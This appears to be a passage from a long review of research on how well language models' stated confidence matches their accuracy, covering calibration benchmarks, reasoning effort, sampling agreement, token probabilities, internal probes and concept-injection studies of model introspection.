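Logic puzzles and reading passages differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty alone. The model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true chance. For a guess *k* and a margin of *r* years, it is

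*p* = Σ *S*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, summed over ages *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*,

where *S*ᵢ is the chance of living to age *i* given what the question says, and *q*ᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. The researchers can therefore compare each stated confidence with an exact probability, without waiting to see whether one person's death proves the guess right.

The models' average confidence was 34.2% with a margin of one year, when the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% with a margin of 20 years, when the true chance was 92.0%. Michael and colleagues also measured how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. A model that guesses well but never adjusts its confidence would have a slope of about 1, and a perfectly calibrated model would have a slope of 0. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, had a slope of 0.996. The six chat models averaged 0.73, and the five reasoning models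 averaged 0.17.

Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. An AI judge found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. But it found such evidence in only one of 751 responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose slope was 0.18, so memorisation probably doesn't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage.

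The effect also appears outside questions about lifespans. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares the confidence of 12 models with their accuracy on a standard and a hard set of tasks. On the standard set, the difference ranged from 2.5 points of underconfidence to 40.8 points of overconfidence. All 12 models were more overconfident on the hard set, where the difference ranged from 19.6 to 62.9 points. This is a problem for anyone who uses the confidence figures to decide which answers to check, because the figures are most inflated where mistakes are most common.

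### What longer reasoning changes

Reasoning models receive extra training to write a long trace before they answer. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared related models at successive stages of this training in *Thinking Out Loud*. The first model in the table is an ordinary chat model. The second learned from long solutions written by a stronger model, and the third is a version of the second with further reinforcement learning on mathematics. AIME is an American mathematics competition. The last column counts the questions each model declined to answer on two tests of factual knowledge, SimpleQA and FreshQA.

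| Model (32 billion parameters) | AIME: right | AIME: ECE | AIME: AUROC | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: ECE | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, chat | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 5.3% | 0.623 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill, trained on solutions | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 7.3% | 0.702 | 76 |
| Skywork, reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 6.8% | 0.624 | 63 |

The large fall in ECE on mathematics from the first model to the second probably came from better answers rather than lower stated confidence. If nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence is roughly accuracy plus ECE, which gives 85% for the first model and 90% for the second. The third model's average confidence cannot have been above 70%, so it seems to have been more cautious. Discrimination improved from each model to the next.

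The second model declined far fewer factual questions than the first but answered only two percentage points more of SimpleQA correctly. It mostly gave wrong answers where the first had said "I don't know." This drawback was smaller in the much larger DeepSeek models. The reasoning model R1 declined 81 questions and the chat model V3 declined 480, but R1 also answered 30% of SimpleQA correctly, compared with V3's 21%, and had a lower ECE.

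A user can also let a reasoning model write for longer without any new training. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, both from early 2025, at three levels of reasoning effort. On graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose much more, as the models became more confident in their wrong answers. Calibration improved on average across the tests. The paper's abstract states that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, which matches the SimpleQA results but not the average.

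ConfidenceBench (July 2026) also suggests that extra reasoning effort eventually stops helping. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. Longer reasoning can solve problems that are within the model's ability, but it cannot supply facts, such as dates, that the model never learned.

Mei and colleagues also tested whether reviewing a model's reasoning improves calibration. They gave the reasoning trace to a fresh session and asked it to find flaws and rate confidence in the answer again. In one case, a model had dated a commission by the artist Jasper Johns to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. The review found that the reasoning relied on rough biographical guesses and lowered the confidence to 20%. These reviews improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened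 it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Confidence can also be estimated by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, University of Tartu, 2026) compares this method with stated confidence across three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Stated confidence is the average confidence given in those samples, and a combined signal is the mean of the two. If the answer in six of eight samples is that the firm can leave the contract, and the average confidence in those six is 90%, agreement is 75% and the combined signal is 82.5%. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

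| Signal | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining the two signals with two samples worked better than using either signal alone with eight. Each sample requires a full reasoning trace, so using fewer reduces computation. Combining the signals helps most when there are few samples, because they then produce quite different rankings of the questions. The benefit shrinks with more samples as the rankings become more alike.

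On law questions, however, agreement among eight samples was more informative than stated confidence. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.574 for a single stated confidence, which is not far above chance, and 0.594 for the average of eight. These results come from mid-sized models answering exam questions, but they give the manager little reason to assume that a model's confidence is as informative about contracts as about algebra. Agreement was also more informative than stated confidence for Ghosh and colleagues' small models, so which signal is better depends on the model as well as the subject.

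Agreement measures how consistently a model gives an answer, not whether the answer is right. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, repeated sampling would have shown that it was guessing. But if a model has learned a common misconception and gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, eight samples will all agree on that answer about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). A thousand samples would only confirm that the model nearly always gives it. The samples vary in their random choice of words, but they all come from the same network with the same gaps in its knowledge.

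Meyer and colleagues found such errors in their trivia test, where they drew three extra answers to each question. All three repeated the mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. With only 17 errors in total, these proportions are very uncertain. Detecting these errors requires information from outside the model, such as the text of the contract. A second model may help unless it learned the same misconception.

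### Figures for frontier models

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions on which models also state their confidence. Scale AI's leaderboard ranks the models by accuracy and also reports their calibration error. Unlike ECE, this error is calculated by squaring the gaps before averaging them and then taking the square root, so large gaps count for more. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's figures for 18 February 2026, including these.

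| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% |

Some of this error may come from mistakes in the exam's answer key. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly replicated the finding.

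Two of the same models looked much better on ConfidenceBench in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, and Gemini was right 82.7% of the time. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 and was right 70.5% of the time. A program that guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875 (0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²), and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, at 0.367.

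The difference between the two results comes largely from the questions. ConfidenceBench includes 50 that nobody could answer without special access, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Most models treated these as guesses and stated 25% confidence. They were right more often than that, so the answer options may have contained clues. A model can pass this part of the test by identifying obviously unanswerable questions, which is easier than detecting a mistake in a plausible chain of reasoning. The comparison with people is at best suggestive, because the benchmark has only 200 questions and one human participant.

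Other tests score a model higher for declining to answer than for answering wrongly, and do not ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 factual questions, which a language model generated from academic and industry sources. Its index runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and refusals leave it unchanged. A score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half.

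When Artificial Analysis launched its reliability benchmark on 16 November 2025, it reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that four of 40 models scored above zero. A program that declined every question would have scored zero, which is higher than the other 36 models scored. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, mostly because it answered more questions correctly.

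The test also reports a hallucination rate, which falls when a model declines a question instead of answering it wrongly. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% right, and Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. By June 2026, the lowest rate it listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A small model can achieve such a rate by declining almost every question, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. The benchmark has since moved to version 1.1, and scores from different dates may not be comparable.

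### How the measurement changes the result

A model's measured confidence in even a single answer depends on how the tester obtains it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions from four datasets and state their confidence. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and computed the token probability of the same answer after different prompts.

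Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 when measured after the bare question, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. Its average AUROC was 0.757 when measured after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a guess and the probability that it was correct. Changing the prompt therefore reversed which signal appeared better. It also raised the average token probability from 0.149 to 0.732. Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction in the prompt. Asking only for a short answer, with no mention of confidence, brought the two signals almost level.

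Once a model's written reasoning has named option C as the answer, the model is very likely to write C next, regardless of how likely C is to be correct. Michael and colleagues therefore considered token probabilities after such reasoning biased.

Stated confidence also depends on the answer the model is rating. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers, models gave a correct trivia answer in the dataset's standard form 11.4 points more confidence than another accepted form of the same answer. They gave a correct answer only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong answer from another model. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more than another model's, although the prompt did not identify the source of either.

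In one test, Michael and colleagues told the models that a supplied answer was their own earlier work and that they must not change it. About half of these answers were false. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence across all these answers was 96%, while o3's was 54%, close to the true share of correct answers. Sonnet 4 did very poorly at spotting false answers, but the instruction may have contributed to this, so the result may not reflect how the model rates answers it actually produced.

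Small changes in how confidence is requested can also affect the results. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the question asking for confidence in the same answers, the stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of them. Del and colleagues tried six ways of obtaining a confidence figure, and AUROC on mathematics ranged from 0.68 to 0.74. Kim and Kang recommend reporting the full prompt and setting any threshold with the prompt that the product will use. If a supplier rewrites an assistant's instructions, a manager's rule of checking every answer below 75% may no longer suit the new figures.

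### Longer tasks and unfamiliar questions

A benchmark score describes a model's performance on a particular set of questions, and results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much scores can differ between two sets. The score also doesn't show why the model stated a given confidence. A model may write 90% because of an internal estimate or out of habit. If it gets nine in ten questions right, the two can look identical, and the difference may appear only on a different set of questions.

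Humanity's Last Exam, ConfidenceBench and the studies of reasoning models all use questions with short answers, so they do not test whether agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, can predict whether they will finish a task. To make that prediction, an agent has to account for work it has not yet done and obstacles it has not yet met. If a task has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and no error can be repaired, the chance of finishing is only 36%. An agent with accurate confidence in each step could still badly misjudge its chance of finishing the task. If the hard-easy effect also applies to agents, they will be most overconfident about the tasks they are least likely to finish.

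An agent's forecast that it will finish a task can be tested in the same way as its confidence in an answer, except that the agent must state its probability of success before it starts, and the tester should ask again at the end, when the agent has seen how the work went. The main obstacle is the number of tasks needed. An agent that is perfectly calibrated at 90% will usually finish between 41 and 49 tasks out of 50, so 50 tasks cannot reliably distinguish it from one that succeeds 85% of the time. A few hundred short questions cost little to run, but a few hundred tasks that each take hours are expensive, and someone has to judge whether the agent finished them.

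## Comparisons of stated confidence with signals inside the model

Researchers who can read a model's token probabilities or internal activity can compare its stated confidence with those signals. They can also check whether the stated confidence predicts what the model does next. These comparisons can help show what the stated confidence measures, which a benchmark score does not. They need care because a mismatch between two signals does not show which one is wrong.

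### Confidence and the decision to answer

A stated confidence might measure how ready a model is to stand by its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with a procedure adapted from animal experiments, in which a rodent makes a choice, then either waits for its reward or gives up and starts again. The model answers a question, and a separate prompt then shows it the answer and asks for its confidence, either as one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. Another prompt asks it to send the answer to a fictitious user or abstain. The model has no information about this decision when it states its confidence.

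Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for the same answers. One measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other measured how well it separated answers the model sent from those it withheld. Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered the questions without writing reasoning traces. The questions came from multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question.

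Labelled confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 (median 0.13). For numerical confidence, the median difference was 0.20, excluding one case in which Gemma 4 wrote 100 almost every time. Calibrated token probabilities predicted the decision and correctness about equally well, with a median difference of 0.02.

The result did not depend on the wording of the decision prompt. The original prompt warned that some questions had no correct option. Without the warning, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of SimpleQA questions instead of 72%, but the median difference for labelled confidence across the models was still 0.16. Kumaran found the same median in four reasoning models on four tests. Their confidence predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test.

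This difference can arise even when confidence is nothing but an honest estimate of correctness. System B from the earlier example was perfectly calibrated and always stated either 90% or 40%. If it sends the 90% answers and withholds the rest, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.79. The difference of 0.21 is larger than the average of 0.16 in Kumaran's data.

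Kumaran recognised this problem and tried to remove the evidence about correctness from the stated confidence. Kumaran fitted a straight line to predict stated confidence from token probability, subtracted the prediction from the stated confidence, and tested the remainder. The table gives average AUROCs for the four models without reasoning traces.

| What remains | Predicting the decision | Predicting correctness |
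|---|---|---|
| Labelled confidence, after subtracting what token probability predicts | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Token probability, after subtracting what labelled confidence predicts | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The rest of the labelled confidence still predicted the decision but predicted correctness no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a separate component, a readiness to commit to the answer.

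The analysis does not fully support that conclusion. Kumaran assumes that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the part not explained by token probability would be noise and would not predict the decision. This is true only if the noise affects the stated figure but not the decision. Suppose two answers have the same token probability, but familiar wording raises the model's confidence in one from 60% to 80%. If the model sends only answers above 70%, it will send that one and not the other. The unexplained part then predicts the decision, even though it reflects only an error in the model's estimate of correctness.

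The analysis shows that something other than the token evidence influences both the stated confidence and the decision, and that it has little to do with whether the answer is right. The analysis cannot show whether this factor is a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief that the answer is correct. Kumaran accepts that such a belief would still count as confidence, so the stated confidence may be honest. Either way, an assistant's statement that it is 90% confident the contract allows an exit would be better evidence that it will stand by its advice than that the advice is correct.

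### Reading and changing the internal state

Kumaran also looked for the decision inside the two Gemma models by training linear classifiers, known as probes, on their internal activity. This activity came from just after the answer, in a text that did not mention the later decision. In Gemma 4, a probe for the later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. The figures for Gemma 3 were 0.95 and 0.64. In both models, the two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activity.

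Unsurprisingly, the decision was easier to predict than correctness. These models always chose the most likely token, so the question, the answer and the prompt completely determined the decision. Correctness also depends on facts that the model may never have learned. It is more useful to compare the correctness probe with the signals available without it. In Gemma 4, the probe did about as well as stated confidence and token probability combined, so it found little knowledge of errors beyond what those signals captured.

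Kumaran tested whether the internal state affects the decision by changing that state. He took the difference between Gemma 4's average activity on its 100 most confident answers and its 100 least confident ones as a direction for stated confidence. He built a direction for token probability in the same way and removed the overlap between the two. He then used the remaining confidence direction to shift the model's activity while it decided whether to abstain on 200 other questions. Shifting it towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. The effect of shifting it towards high confidence was smaller, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with. The direction specific to token probability also changed the abstention rate.

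The decision therefore depends partly on activity linked to stated confidence but separate from token probability. The experiment does not show that the model uses the confidence it has stated, because the change acted directly on the decision. It also covers only one model; in Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate. Concept-injection experiments, which insert a known idea into a model's activity and ask the model to report it, test the link between internal state and report more directly.

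### Agreement between stated confidence and token probability

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model answered questions and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Across individual questions, the correlation between this rating and the token probability of the chosen option averaged 0.135.

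Averaging stated confidence and token probabilities for each combination of model, task and prompt raised the correlation between them to 0.48. A model with high token probabilities on a task therefore also tended to state high confidence on that task. The correlation was weak across individual questions, which is the comparison someone needs when deciding which answers to check.

Part of the explanation is statistical, since two signals cannot correlate unless both vary. Many instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, had token probabilities near 1 and stated confidence near the maximum. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel because the differences between internal states are lost when they all lead the model to write 9 out of 10. More varied stated confidence correlated more strongly with token probabilities but also tended to lie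 further from them.

Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher average correlation than their base models (0.172 against 0.118), but the difference could be due to chance. The instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was clearly less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.287 against 0.191. The paper also reports closer agreement on easier tasks, but the trend across the eight tasks was not statistically reliable.

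Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the start of the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability. Instructing the model to reflect the probabilities in its final layer made no significant difference. If a manager praises an assistant before asking about a contract, the praise may raise the assistant's stated confidence.

Stated confidence can still help to rank answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting the votes by the model's stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, raised this to 78.3%. They offer this small test of one model as an illustration.

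### Phrases such as "probably"

A model might use "probably" differently from people and still be informative, as long as it uses the word consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. They measured internal confidence by asking each question repeatedly and taking the share of extra answers that did not contradict a given sentence. They then averaged this share over all sentences containing a phrase to get the phrase's typical confidence for that model and dataset.

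For GPT-5, the typical confidence of a phrase differed from the measured confidence of individual sentences by an average of 11 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset. On other datasets the average difference was 26 points. All 13 models did worse on other datasets. The same phrase may therefore indicate one level of confidence in answers about contracts and another in answers about tax.

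The order of the phrases looked more stable. For 11 of the models, the rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68. Much of this stability came from sentences with no hedge, which the researchers had counted as a separate phrase. Without those sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B. Readers can give some weight to whether a statement is hedged, but they have less reason to assume that "probably" signals more confidence than "I think".

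### Hesitation in reasoning traces

Reasoning traces contain many phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", which a reader may take as signs of doubt. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of reasoning steps with internal confidence in seven models on five datasets. They had another model rate how decisive each step sounded, and they estimated internal confidence in three ways. The table shows the average estimates for two of the models on AIME, a mathematics competition.

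| Estimate | Method | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Weights token probabilities by internal activity and carries confidence over from earlier steps | 0.763 | 0.885 |
| Token concentration | Measures how strongly the model favours a few possible next tokens | 0.909 | 0.795 |
| Resampling | Restarts the trace before a step ten times and counts the continuations consistent with that step | 0.734 | 0.787 |

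The smaller model looks more confident than the larger one when confidence is estimated from token concentration, but less confident when it is estimated from hidden states or resampling. Across whole traces, the decisiveness of the wording had a correlation of 0.63 with token concentration but only 0.10 with resampling. Token concentration may track the wording more closely because it partly reflects how predictable the wording is. Without an independent reason to prefer one estimate, any claim that a trace misreports the model's confidence depends on which estimate is used.

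The scores for faithfulness are also hard to interpret. For each step, Gani and colleagues calculate

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a related score that gives every level of internal confidence equal weight. It treats 0.5 as meaning that wording is independent of confidence, and puts the best current models between 0.5 and 0.7. A model that always sounded completely certain would score 0.5, but one that always sounded moderately certain, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would score 0.75, even though its wording would be just as uninformative. A high score can therefore result merely from decisiveness and internal confidence having similar averages. Gani and colleagues' version covers only the range of confidence a model uses. On that version, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 0.9 on AIME when its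 decisiveness and internal confidence were both close to the maximum.

Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on long reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, average decisiveness fell from 0.80 in the original to 0.46 in the trained version. Internal confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89 when measured from hidden states and from 0.74 to 0.79 when measured from token concentration. The model had learned to write hesitations and corrections without becoming less confident by either measure. Prompts asking for more faithful wording improved accuracy but left faithfulness almost unchanged.

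### When token probability is the better guide

A difference between stated confidence and token probability counts against the stated confidence only if token probability is the better predictor of correctness. Kumaran's results show that it is in some cases but not others. The table gives the AUROC for correctness in some of the combinations tested, using labelled confidence.

| Model | Reasoning trace | Test | Stated confidence | Token probability |
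|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | SimpleQA | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 | No | MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 | No | MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 | Yes | MMLU-Pro | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | MMLU-Pro | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Token probability was better than stated confidence in all eight combinations without a reasoning trace. With a trace, stated confidence was better in four of the seven combinations for which Kumaran had both signals. For Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence was better only when the model wrote a trace.

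When a model answers a multiple-choice question without a reasoning trace, it chooses among the options in a single token, and the probabilities of the options show how close the choice was. These probabilities contain much less information once the model has settled on an option in a trace. To reduce this problem, Kumaran cut the traces for SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro at 95% of their length and asked for the model's current answer. On harder questions from SuperGPQA, Gemini often had not settled on an answer by that point, so Kumaran had to use the full trace.

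Token probabilities can rank answers well and still be far too high. Kumaran calibrated them by dividing each option's score by a number, the temperature, before converting the scores to probabilities. The best temperatures for the models without traces ranged from 3.4 to 7.8. If one of four options scores 10 points above each of the others, its raw probability is 99.99%, but at a temperature of 5 it is only 71%. If the model's stated confidence were 75%, calibration would shrink the gap between that and the token probability from about 25 percentage points to about 4.

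Zhang and colleagues used raw token probabilities, which they say are not a true measure of a model's uncertainty. They found a correlation of 0.135 between stated confidence and token probability, which is too low for one to substitute for the other but does not show which one is misleading. Kim and Kang found that changing the prompt reversed the ranking of the two signals, which is another reason for caution. A supplier can find out which signal is misleading for its own assistant by testing both on answers already known to be right or wrong. If both carry some information, a disagreement between them is a useful warning. Zhang and colleagues suggest extra checks when stated confidence is high and token probability is low.

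### Noticing an error during reasoning

Comparing stated confidence with the location of an actual mistake is a firmer test than comparing it with another confidence signal. Theron did this in the step-confidence study described earlier, which found that four small models rarely lowered their stated confidence at their own errors. The models made 15,200 attempts at school and competition mathematics problems. Theron analysed only problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so that failures would not simply reflect problems beyond its ability. This left 2,017 solutions with an error.

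Among steps at the same position in a solution, the models' confidence that everything so far was correct separated sound solutions from those that had already gone wrong little or no better than chance (AUROC 0.500 to 0.561). The step number was a better predictor (AUROC 0.69 to 0.74), because later steps are more likely to come after a mistake. Llama's confidence did respond slightly to errors, falling by at least ten points at 8.7% of them, compared with 4.1% of matching steps in correct solutions.

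The models also stated nearly the same confidence in the whole solution so far as in the latest step. Their confidence in the whole solution should have fallen as uncertain steps accumulated, because each one lowers the chance that every step is right.

Theron, the study's only author, checked the error locations by hand. One of the four models contributed only 25 problems. Theron did not compare stated confidence with token probabilities or ask the models to review their steps afterwards in a fresh session, so the study cannot show whether the models failed to detect their errors or detected them without lowering their stated confidence.

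A separate monitor could insert a low confidence figure wherever it suspects an error, but its false alarms would turn some correct solutions into wrong ones. When Llama was told to recheck its work whenever confidence fell below 50%, inserting a low figure instead of a high one raised its share of correct answers by 15.9 points at an error and lowered it by 22.8 points at a correct step. The monitor would therefore help overall only if more than 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8), or about 59%, of its warnings were correct. For Mistral the threshold was 81%. False alarms also add up when a monitor checks every step. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, it will interrupt about 23% of solutions during the five correct steps before an error at the sixth.

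## Experiments that change a model's internal state and ask it to report

Theron's study did not show whether the models missed their own errors or detected them without reporting it. To find out, a researcher has to know what is in the model's internal state when the model reports on it, and the simplest way to know is to insert known content into that state.

### Why asking the model is not enough

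Language models learn from text in which people often describe their own thoughts, so they can write a convincing account of hesitation or certainty whether or not it matches anything inside them. If the manager asks whether the assistant had doubts about clause 14, it may answer that it weighed two readings before choosing one. But it might write the same after any hard question, and asking again only produces more text of the same kind. People also give sincere but invented explanations of their own behaviour, which psychologists call confabulation.

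Such a report would be more useful if the model had privileged access to its own state, meaning that its report drew on internal information that an outside reader of the conversation lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can recognise in themselves without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it from outward signs.

One early claim of this kind concerned sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks the next word. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues replied that a model asked for a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature, a guess any reader could make. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a later test in which models predicted their own temperature no better than they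 predicted the temperature of other models.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing the models' internal states himself. He tested nine Claude models from Anthropic, his employer, which first published the study in October 2025.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the numbers at one layer just before the reply. He then subtracted the average for the same request with other words, which left a pattern *v* specific to bread. Adding this pattern during an unrelated task changes the activity at that layer from *h* to

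*h* + α*v*,

where α is the strength of the injection.

In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into it and would do so on some trials, and then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection started just before this question and continued through the reply. In the comparison runs, Lindsey used the same text but injected nothing. To succeed, the model had to say it detected a thought before writing the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Otherwise, it could have inferred the injection from what it had already written.

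Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words at the best setting Lindsey found, which used a moderate injection strength and a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 runs without an injection, so a false-positive rate much above 3% is unlikely.

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. The check has to be repeated for each model. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) applied it to small models, with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and concluded that injections did make them more likely to answer yes.

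Opus 4.1 also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the injected concept. People who use an assistant at work don't warn it that its internal state may be disturbed, so this lower rate is probably more relevant.

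Lindsey ran three further experiments on related abilities. In one, he injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. All the models could both copy out the sentence and name the injected concept more often than chance, so the injection had not simply replaced what they read. In another, he told models to think about aquariums while writing a sentence on something else. The models' internal pattern for aquariums was stronger than when he told them not to think about them, although Lindsey notes that this may not require introspection.

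The remaining experiment comes closest to a reliability report. Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind, but forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the forced word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the word did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on a record of its earlier activity, and altering that record could make the answer wrong.

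Lindsey sets four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims knowledge it does not have |
| Grounding | A different state would lead to a different description | A model calls itself a transformer only because training taught it to |
| Internality | The state affects the description without passing through the model's written output | A model rereads its last few sentences and concludes that it is obsessed with bread |
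| Metacognitive representation | The model registers something about the state before putting it into words | An impulse to say "love" completes the sentence "I am thinking about love" |

Grounding and internality separate introspection from a lucky guess. Lindsey tested both directly by controlling the model's internal state and requiring the model to report detection before any mention of the concept. His evidence for the fourth criterion is indirect. An impulse to say "bread" would not by itself lead a model to answer yes when asked whether it detects an injected thought, so some further step must connect the impulse to the answer.

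### Detecting a change without knowing what it was

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected an injection and named the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured detection and naming separately in two large open models, using 821 concepts. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across layers, averaged over injection strengths and counting only coherent replies.

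| Model | Claimed to detect an injection | Also named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% |

The last column is the one comparable to Lindsey's 20%. The models often reported correctly that a concept had been injected but named the wrong one. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, regardless of the injected concept.

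Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning the model notices that something is unusual but not what it is. They think correct names appear later because the injection keeps pushing the text towards the concept. They tested this by stopping the injection at the end of the question. Qwen still detected injections about as often, but at the middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply and correct ones came later, at around 43 words for one layer, which also supports their explanation.

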